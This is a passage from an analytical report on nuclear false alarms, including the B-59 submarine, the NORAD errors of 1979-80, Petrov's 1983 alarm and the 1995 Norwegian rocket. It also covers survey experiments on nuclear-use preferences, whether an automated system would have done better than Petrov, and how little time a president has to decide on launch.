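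Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part in the incident, so those details come from other people. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told an interviewer in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down. Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Three of B-59's crew also said that Savitsky had ordered the dive and called for the torpedo. Neither they nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower.

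The captain's orders may not have allowed him to use the submarine's nuclear torpedo. Daily Kos' *National Security Archive* (2003), a repost of material from a conference on the crisis, describes orders that permitted its use if the submarine had a hole in its hull. A captain who believed that war had started would probably have felt free to use it anyway.

A Russian newspaper first published the story in 1995, but it drew wide attention only after a conference in Havana in 2002. That October, Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. In Ketov's version, the blocked stairway mattered nearly as much as Arkhipov did.

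### NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles) showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing software on its warning computers, and a simulated attack had got into the live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the mismatch in less than a minute. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes.

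Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

The cause of the false alarm is uncertain, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. People had certainly made the failure more likely. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes a record in which NORAD officers explained that their request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's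 audit office.

Brown also assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. But test data appeared as real twice more within four months, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) traces the second case to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position after receiving a mistaken instruction. Staff caught both errors immediately, which was easier than in November because they knew tests were under way.

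### NORAD, June 1980

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events from declassified records, which disagree on some details.

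| Time (Eastern) | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC apparently telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's screen cleared | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything; SAC had the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
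| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37–2:39 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | The Pentagon duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | Probably the Pentagon: 220 intercontinental missiles that had already landed | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49–2:51 | | The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference; the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
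| 2:54–2:58 | | NORAD formally reported no attack; the conference and SAC's alert ended |

The officers had good reasons to disbelieve the data. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the incident lasted half an hour and escalated to a second, higher-level conference. The senators said this conference was meant to end the matter and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous" and thinks neither conference should have taken place.

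To find the fault, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration, and the false missiles reappeared on 6 June. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The conference ended within four minutes of the first false display, but SAC took another 13 minutes to end its alert. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack. After these incidents, SAC told him to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions. Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything", because operators have checklists to follow and these officers gave a lot of weight to a display that their own sensors contradicted.

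Senators Hart and Goldwater thought that sending the crews out was prudent and that the United States was nowhere near starting a nuclear war. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' view is more convincing for June 1980, because the crews could easily shut their engines down again and many steps remained before anyone could have launched a weapon.

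One story suggests that a senior official came much closer to acting. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him about a call he got at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to wake Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

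*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this episode in November 1979, but Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980, and the hour and numbers fit that alarm better. The account is Gates's retelling of Brzezinski's memory. If it is accurate, Brzezinski showed no restraint and stopped because of the sensor data.

### Petrov, September 1983

The best-known case came at a worse time, in September 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system called Oko. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system's computer reported one American missile launch and then four more.

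Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to line up that night. The next year, the Soviets apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he judged it false instead. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) recounts that he had learned to expect an all-out American attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This was limited evidence, because radar would not have detected real missiles until minutes later.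 The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning instead of the radars' 15, so Petrov's judgement was most useful before the radars could check the warning.

There is no serious reason to doubt that the alarm happened or that Petrov made the right decision. But his own account is the source for his reasons, the pressure on him and his belief that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat. Retellings differ on whether he kept quiet or telephoned his superiors to say the warning was false. Forden and colleagues think the General Staff may have received the warning automatically, since Petrov recalled them calling him for more information.

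Petrov's job was to say whether the warning was real, and he had no authority to launch anything. At least three more command centres stood between his bunker and the political leadership, and any of them might have spotted the error. Soviet leaders were also unlikely to launch before nuclear weapons exploded on their territory, although the former officers whom Hines and his colleagues interviewed disagreed about this. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

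### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station detected what looked like a four-stage missile rising off northern Norway. Its altitude and distance resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian authorities, as the Oslo Nuclear Project notes, but the warning crew did not know what they were looking at.

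The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The rocket's flight lasted about 20 minutes, and Russia did not respond with force. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) asks whether this was "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", as a former CIA official called it. It probably wasn't, because Russia and the United States were not in a crisis, and a single missile should have looked even less like an American attack than the five that seemed too few in 1983. The original mistake was administrative, since Norway's notice had not reached the people who needed it.

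### What held people back?

Independent evidence was the main reason for restraint in the American alarms. It also mattered on B-59, if Arkhipov did recognise the signals. Petrov had little independent evidence and relied on reasoning about how the United States would fight.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed at SAC. He doubted the warning because "nobody starts a war with five missiles," but SAC's screen showed 2,020, which is about what an all-out attack should look like. The American officers were protected from error because they could check the sensors. Petrov could not yet get a useful answer from radar, but the false attack he saw was implausibly small. If the two errors had been swapped, both Petrov and the American officers would have lost their best reason for doubt.

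Freedom to depart from procedure helped Petrov, and it had also helped in October 1979, when a radar reported a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Odom, who was on the conference call, told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the Pentagon's duty officers should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski and Brown, but had considered it and held off. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The same freedom also carries risks, because an officer could dismiss a true warning or a frightened captain could disregard his orders.

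Instinct is harder to credit for the restraint in these cases. Petrov said he had a gut feeling, but he also gave reasons for it. If the crew's accounts are right, Savitsky's instinct was to fire.

The political climate may have mattered as much as anything the officers did. The 1995 alarm came in a calm period, and those of 1979 and 1980 came when relations were poor but nobody expected imminent war. Only the B-59 incident and Petrov's alarm tested people at a highly dangerous moment, and accounts of those two cases depend most on personal testimony.

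### Were they just lucky?

All five incidents ended without nuclear war, but this is weak evidence that restraint is reliable. Suppose each had the same chance, q, of ending in war. The chance that all five would end peacefully is (1 − q)⁵, which is 95 percent if q is 1 percent and still 59 percent if q is 10 percent. Someone who initially thought these two values of q were equally likely should, after five peaceful endings, think there is only about a 62 percent chance that q is 1 percent.

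Even that may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that a failure would have appeared in the record. If a failure would have left nobody to write the history, every historian will find five peaceful endings out of five, whether q was 1 percent or 30 percent. This selection problem is most serious for wars that would have killed nearly everyone. A smaller nuclear war would have left plenty of historians, so the absence of one is still some evidence about q.

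The record also has gaps. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that their equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody logged these events before June 1980. B-59's near-launch does not appear in the report the submarine commanders drafted two months later. No one knows how many close calls there were, or whether the known ones are typical.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case for luck in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he argued that the false alarms could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thought that defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting deeper flaws in parts of the command system. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a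 training exercise, and one looked at first as if it could be heading for the United States. The chip failed 11 weeks later. If it had failed that morning, officers checking their sensors for reassurance would have found real missiles in flight.

Brown drew the opposite lesson from 1979. He told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could build on each other, and that its design let human judgement override computer mistakes. Figures for the 18 months to the end of June 1980 give him some support. Officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, but only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the president.

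The record of close calls is better evidence than survival alone, because it shows which check caught each error and how many checks were left. If three independent checks each miss one false alarm in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. On the submarine B-59, almost no checks were left, whereas the response to the NORAD false alarms stopped well short of a launch decision.

The case for layered checks is weakest in its assumption that the checks are independent. In June 1980 the same faulty chip sent bad numbers to both SAC and the Pentagon, and they caught the error because they had sensor feeds that did not pass through it. A crisis can weaken every human check at once, since all the officers involved will have read the same alarming news. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Blair believed the safeguards had also weakened after American war plans added an option to launch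 under attack in the late 1970s. The layered checks are good evidence that people can handle false alarms in ordinary times, but there is little evidence besides Petrov's case about how they would handle one during a war scare.

### Would a machine in Petrov's place have launched?

People often say that an AI system would have launched nuclear weapons where humans held back. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says more cautiously that a system trained on the doctrine of the time might have launched, but that a very good AI might have held back.

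The strong version assumes that the machine could launch missiles, which Petrov could not. A machine that did his job would have sent a mistaken report to the General Staff, and a launch would still have required people there to act on it. Brookings also assumes that Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation, which is doubtful.

What a machine would have done in Petrov's place depends on how engineers had built it. Oko's computer had already reported sunlight as missiles, and a machine that accepted Oko's reports would have repeated the mistake. But Petrov's main reason for doubt would have been easy to program as a rule not to confirm an attack by fewer than, say, 50 missiles until radar had also detected it. Perimeter would not have launched either, since it waited for nuclear explosions.

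Someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and it could cause a real attack to be dismissed, because a small strike meant to kill the leadership would look just like a false alarm. Brookings points out that another officer might have read the five missiles as such a strike. Petrov's distrust of the system itself would have been harder to program. Knowing that Oko was new was enough to make him wary. The designers had not expected the reflections, so a machine trained on their simulated launches would probably have had no examples of these reflections and no basis for lowering its confidence.

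The comparison is also unfair to machines because it sets a badly designed one against an officer famous for having been right. A machine might have done better on B-59. If the orders reserved the nuclear torpedo for a submarine with a hole in its hull, a machine that followed them literally would not have fired. The submarine's hull was intact, but by Ketov's account Savitsky called for the torpedo.

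## How do people choose in nuclear-decision experiments?

Only a few people faced the false alarms described above, and nobody can rerun those events with one detail changed. Experimenters can instead invent a crisis, randomly assign people different versions of it, and see which details change their choices. But they can't reproduce the knowledge that real people will die.

### A war with Iran

Most of the experiments in this section build on a hypothetical war scenario from *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017). Sagan and Valentino asked whether Americans had come since 1945 to see nuclear weapons and the killing of civilians as taboo. Their scenario updated Harry Truman's decision to bomb Japan. The United States is fighting Iran, and the president must choose between a ground assault on Tehran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and an air strike on an Iranian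 city that would end the war.

About 56 percent of participants preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from Sagan's research centre at Stanford, adds that 67 percent preferred a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000. Because the conventional bombing and the first nuclear strike would kill the same number of people, the 11-point gap roughly measures how much participants objected to the nuclear weapon itself, which was not very much.

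Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would support a president who ordered the strike. In every version, at least 59 percent said they would, even if they would have chosen differently, War on the Rocks reported. For the strike that would kill 2 million, this support was about 11 points higher than the share who preferred the strike. Some of this support is probably deference to presidents, but fear of public anger still might not hold a president back. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that Americans' support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

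### Soldiers and civilians

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who has studied risk for decades, and his co-author Daniel Post used to advise US Strategic Command on nuclear strikes. In September and October 2024, the team surveyed 2,957 American adults online, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans.

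Participants read a mock news story in which Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 sailors, the number of Americans who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades and is certain to win, but its advance is slow. The president could end the war sooner by dropping one nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city.

There were fourteen versions of the survey. In twelve of them, the bomb would prevent all further American deaths. These versions differed in how many soldiers would die if the ground war continued, and in whether the bomb would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Two of the twelve gave no figure for soldiers and mentioned political tension and public opposition at home instead. The supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* has the counts behind these percentages:

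| American deaths if the ground war continues | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each percentage comes from only about 200 people, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Most people chose the ground war in every version except one, where they split evenly. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of soldiers at risk, and more than a fifth of people would have used the bomb to save 100 soldiers in a war their country was already winning.

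The number of civilians mattered much less. When 100 soldiers were at risk, support was about the same for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians (1,000 for each soldier saved) as for one that would kill 2 million (20,000 for each soldier saved). Slovic and colleagues explain this by psychic numbing, the tendency for feelings to stop growing as a death toll rises. Each group saw only one of these death tolls, and both are enormous. If leaders are numb in the same way, they may not be much more reluctant to strike when a briefing lists millions of casualties than when it lists hundreds of thousands.

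Numbing is probably only part of the explanation. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are always wrong will refuse both strikes, and someone who puts American soldiers above everything will accept both, whether or not they feel the difference between the death tolls. The death toll began to matter at 20,000 soldiers, apparently because people started comparing the ratio of people killed to soldiers protected. One participant wrote that killing 2 million people to protect 40,000 was unacceptable but that killing 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans was "ok".

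### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes a similar flattening for losses and gains in general. The first deaths upset people most, and each further death adds less to their distress. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of losing soldiers grows with the square root of the number who die. Losing 8,000 then causes 89 units of pain, losing 12,000 causes 110 and losing 20,000 causes 141. Saving 8,000 lives relieves 89 units if it cuts the toll from 8,000 to zero, but only 31 if it cuts the toll from 20,000 to 12,000.

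Slovic and colleagues tested this in their last two versions, where the bomb reduced American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. Fewer people chose it than when it reduced deaths from 8,000 to zero, and the researchers calculated a 98 percent probability that the difference was real. For the larger strike alone, the probability was only 85 percent. The result fits prospect theory, but a simpler explanation is that people may see a nuclear strike as a failure if 12,000 soldiers still die.

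The same curve affects how people treat risk. Suppose a general must choose between losing 8,000 soldiers for certain and taking a gamble with an even chance of losing nobody or 20,000. The gamble would kill 10,000 on average, so a leader who minimised expected deaths would refuse it. But its average pain is half of 141, or about 71 units, compared with 89 for the certain loss, so the general gambles. If the choice is instead between saving 8,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving 20,000 or nobody, the general takes the certain option because its value is 89 units and the gamble's average value is 71, even though the gamble would save more people on average.

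People therefore tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. A leader who is losing a war is choosing between losses and may gamble on a nuclear strike that could either rescue the situation or make it far worse. In this report's earlier model of a first strike, 100 units of loss were exactly five times as bad as 20, but according to prospect theory, people don't feel losses in proportion to their size. The Iran surveys did not test this part of the theory because their story presented the results of each option as reliable forecasts and offered no gamble.

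### Anger and punishment

People also judge risks by how they feel about them, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. Post, Slovic and McDermott explain in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* that frightened people see more danger and act more cautiously, while angry people see less danger and take more risks. Deterrence relies on leaders feeling afraid, as Brezhnev did when he trembled over the button in 1972.

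Post and his co-authors asked people how they would feel after a significant military escalation against them. In the military sample, whose size the article does not give, 89 percent expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29 percent expected high levels of fear. People are unreliable at predicting their own emotions, and expecting to feel angry is far from deciding to launch. But the result is evidence against the idea that military training replaces anger with calculation.

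In the Iran surveys, Slovic and colleagues measured a related attitude, how much a person wants wrongdoers to suffer. They asked eight questions about matters such as the death penalty, belief in Hell and whether some people deserve to suffer. Among those who gave at least five punitive answers, 47 percent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with about 10 percent of those who gave one or none. For the larger strike, the figures were 43 and 8 percent.

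This also seemed to explain most of the gap between the parties. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to prefer the smaller strike (43.5 percent against 20.6), but among the most punitive people in each party the figures were almost identical. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the difference is more psychological than political. That conclusion is too strong, because their index also counts opposition to abortion, support for gun rights and support for keeping Confederate monuments. Controlling for an index built partly from Republican positions will make party seem unimportant.

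Women were more willing than men to use the bomb in all ten versions that said how many soldiers were at risk and reduced that number to zero, though women more often had only a slight preference. When the story did not mention soldiers' deaths, men were more willing. The researchers think women were more concerned with protecting the troops. If so, compassion can lead people towards a nuclear strike or away from one, depending on whose deaths the briefing describes.

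Participants also explained their choices in writing, and researchers sorted these explanations by theme. Of the 198 people who wrote mainly about payback, 27 percent chose to kill 2 million civilians, a far higher share than in any other large group. The 553 people who wrote mainly that one nuclear attack would invite others made up less than a quarter of the sample, and nearly 99 percent of them chose the ground war. They looked ahead to the consequences and held back, which is close to the restraint that deterrence theorists had in mind.

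### Changing the menu

Later in the survey, the researchers offered everyone all three options: the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill 2 million.

| | People who first saw the smaller strike (1,227) | People who first saw the larger strike (1,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred a strike at first | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Then chose the smaller strike | 28.2% | 34.9% |
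| Then chose the larger strike | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Then chose either strike | 32.2% | 40.0% |

The article by Post, Slovic and McDermott reports that "37.4 percent of respondents changed their preference" when the smaller strike became available, but this is correct only for the people who had first seen the larger strike. Of those 1,226 people, 458 changed their answer, but only 176 (14 percent of the 1,226) moved from the ground war to a nuclear strike. Another 259 switched from the larger bomb to the smaller one, and 23 gave up on bombing. Among the people who had first seen the smaller strike, 10 percent changed their answer in any direction.

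The result shows little sign of a decoy effect, although the article also calls it one, as does Scientific American. In a decoy effect, adding a clearly worse option makes an existing one look better, as when an overpriced medium popcorn makes the large look like a good deal. The proper test is to add the larger strike for people who had seen only the smaller one, and there support for a nuclear strike went only from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* itself says that the big shift in the other group was not a decoy effect.

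Even that shift is less irrational than it looks. Suppose someone thinks that killing 100,000 civilians to save the troops is justified but killing 2 million is not. This person will choose a ground war if the larger strike is the only alternative, but will choose the smaller strike if it is also offered. Their values are the same in both cases, but the first case doesn't include the option they prefer.

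The last row of the table is better evidence that choices are unstable. By then both groups had the same three options and the same information, and the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random. The only difference was which strike they had seen first. In one group, 40 percent wanted to use a nuclear weapon, compared with 32 percent in the other, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance in groups of this size. People who had first seen the strike that would kill 2 million seem to have been relieved to see one that would kill 100,000. One wrote, "I hate that I'm thinking this way", and then called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

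A president would also choose from a list of options, which staff write now and software may later help them write. If they list an enormous strike first and then a "limited" one, they may unintentionally push a president towards using nuclear weapons. Other options can draw people away from nuclear use. When Sagan and Valentino added a diplomatic settlement to their scenario, just over 40 percent of people chose it, according to Zhang (2017) in the *Harvard Crimson*.

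### Fifteen minutes as president

The surveys gave people as long as they liked to decide on a first strike against a country that could not strike back with nuclear weapons. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, in which the participant plays a US president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way. The player has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, IFSH.

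Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says Weiner and Kütt ran the study from September to December 2021 with students at Princeton and policy professionals in Washington. Kütt told the *Guardian*, in a report that ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* reposted, that most people picked one of the three strikes on offer and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway.

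In a talk summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the two researchers concluded that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in this situation. There is little public evidence for that conclusion. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and player interviews, but delayed their release until December 2025. Even a high rate of launching would not prove irrationality, since a player might sincerely believe that a president has to retaliate. People who put on a headset to play a president in a nuclear war may also feel that they are supposed to launch.

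That last possibility led Weiner and her colleagues to run a more useful experiment. A president can always decline to launch, but advisers who present three war plans may not mention that option. The researchers gave some survey participants only a choice of strikes and gave others an explicit option not to launch. More people refused to launch when that option was listed, and the increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner told Scientific American that participants "didn't have the presence of mind" to ask for something that wasn't on the list.

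Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, summarise the same research more strongly, writing that many people choose not to launch when they see that option and that most choose some form of retaliation when they don't. Neither account gives percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Survey participants may also have assumed that they had to choose one of the listed options. But a president could similarly take the absence of a fourth option as a sign that the advisers had already ruled it out.

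Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality explains why this would happen. Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people lack the time, information and mental capacity to compare every possible action, so they rely on shortcuts. Choosing from the list in front of you is one of them. It works well in a restaurant, but in a nuclear crisis it gives whoever wrote the list some of the president's power, and more of it when the president has less time to think.

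Weiner wants a rule requiring advisers to present the option not to launch as prominently as the strikes, and she sees "no harm" in it. The rule would take almost nothing to implement and would give the president no new powers. But if it works, it makes retaliation less likely, which could weaken deterrence, since that depends on adversaries expecting retaliation. The harm is probably small, because an adversary could hardly count on a line in a briefing book to prevent retaliation. The same line could matter a great deal to a president facing a false alarm.

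### Leaders nobody contradicts

Bounded rationality is a bigger problem when people don't recognise their limits. Overconfidence means being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, Rose McDermott, a political scientist and one of Slovic's co-authors, argues that it is especially dangerous in nuclear politics. She cites simulated war games in which more confident players were more likely to attack because they expected to win. Weather forecasters learn to predict rain well because they find out the next day whether they were right, but no leader has had that kind of practice with nuclear war.

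McDermott also describes how a good story can distort judgement. In a Cold War study by the psychologist Scott Plous, people thought that a nuclear war growing out of a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. This is impossible, because the broader category includes the NATO-Soviet war. A leader who hears a coherent account of why the enemy is about to attack could overestimate the probability of an attack in the same way.

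McDermott thinks the danger is greatest with personalist leaders, who face few checks from parties, courts or the public. They choose advisers for loyalty over competence, so they hear less bad news. Their rise to power also rewarded them for trusting their instincts. Vladimir Putin expected to defeat Ukraine in three days, but the war was about to enter its fourth year when McDermott wrote. She suggests that leaders ask why they might be wrong and appoint someone to argue against them, but concedes that those who most need to do this are the least likely to.

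McDermott bases this argument on general psychology and a few examples, and does not directly compare personalist leaders with others in nuclear crises. Her best example is a democratic leader, President Carter. In 1980 he was planning a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran and became frustrated with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who opposed it. Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance would be away. Sole authority also removes most institutional checks on an American president at the moment of launch, so the contrast between personalist and democratic leaders is smaller for this decision than for most others.

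### Would a president choose differently?

Unlike presidents, people who volunteer for online surveys have no briefings, advisers or responsibility for what happens, and nobody will remember their answers. They also aren't typical Americans. Slovic and colleagues' participants had a median age of 41, most had attended college, and in the 20,000-soldier scenario they were 10 to 12 percentage points less willing to use the bomb than Sagan and Valentino's sample. Sagan and Valentino found more support for using it among people over 60, the age group of several recent presidents.

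Experiments on people closer to power only partly support the objection. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers asked 103 British members of parliament and 826 American and British government employees in policy roles to imagine that they were advising their country's leader. In one scenario, Iran had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops in an attack that included chemical weapons. A nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, and a conventional strike had a moderate chance. Some participants read that about 80 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that about 80 percent opposed it.

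| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American officials | 34% | 57% |
| British officials | 26% | 42% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% |

The result for MPs fell just short of statistical significance, probably because so few took part. The effect was weaker in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, and was statistically significant there only among the British officials. The experiment suggests that surveys of the public matter even if leaders think differently from voters, because officials take voters' views into account.

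The table also shows that officials are not uniformly cautious, since a third of the American officials leaned towards a nuclear strike that they believed the public opposed. But the researchers recruited the officials through Prolific, the online survey platform that Slovic and colleagues also used, and few of them can have been involved in a nuclear decision. The MPs are the more convincing elite sample, and they were the most reluctant. None of these groups answered the question about soldiers and civilians that the public did, so these results can't show how far their views differ from the public's.

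The sceptics' best evidence is that American presidents accepted heavy losses in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although the surveys suggest that many people would have supported using them to avoid much smaller losses. Slovic and colleagues attribute this restraint partly to fresh memories of Hiroshima and fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union and China, and they worry that both have faded.

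But those presidents also faced a harder choice than the survey participants did. In the Iran story, the bomb reliably ends the war and no other nuclear power responds. This leaves out most of a president's practical reasons for refusing, so the survey probably exaggerates how readily a real president would strike first. The survey is much weaker evidence of what a president would do if he or she believed that missiles were already in the air. Fear of starting a nuclear war would no longer be a restraint, because the president would think one had begun.

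## What does a faster decision do to judgement?

A president who believes that missiles are on their way can wait for them to land before responding. Time is short only because the United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them, and that option expires within minutes. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates, minute by minute, how long a president would have to use it.

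### Where the minutes go

In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a Russian launch within a minute. By minute 4, warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that it threatens North America. If their confidence is medium or high, staff spend the next five minutes getting the president and any available advisers onto a call. The head of STRATCOM then has about one minute to describe the attack, set out the possible responses and the civilian deaths each would cause in Russia, and recommend a response. The president has until about minute 17 to decide. After that, the Pentagon has to confirm the president's identity and send the order, and the missile crews have to carry it out.

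| Minutes needed to | Land-based missiles from Russia | Submarine missiles with a 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and make a first assessment | 4 | 4 |
| Reach the president and advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Brief the president | 1 | 1 |
| Give, authenticate and transmit the order | 3 | 3 |
| Check the order and unlock the missiles | 2 | 2 |
| Launch the silo missiles in sequence | 5 | 5 |
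| Total | 20 | 20 |
| First warheads land at minute | 27 | 15 |
| **Left for thought** | **7** | **None (5 minutes short)** |

The submarine column is only an illustration that applies Blair's durations to a typical flight time for a submarine-launched missile. Some steps would go faster in practice. The Federation of American Scientists expects that in a massive surprise attack, officers would bring in the president immediately. Even if that saved all five minutes of the second step, there would still be no time left to think.

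A submarine's missiles could arrive sooner if they flew on a flatter path. CIA (1982) analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was developing missiles to do this, and thought its existing ones would need extensive changes. But Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the American and former Soviet missiles of the time could already attack bomber bases this way. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no time for a decision before they hit.

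Estimates of decision time for the land-based attack also differ. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's view that a president would have at most 10 minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". The estimates may differ partly because they count different periods as time to think. In Blair's timeline, the president is already deliberating when ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. A president who waited until minute 15 for that confirmation would have two minutes left, close to Lewis's figure.

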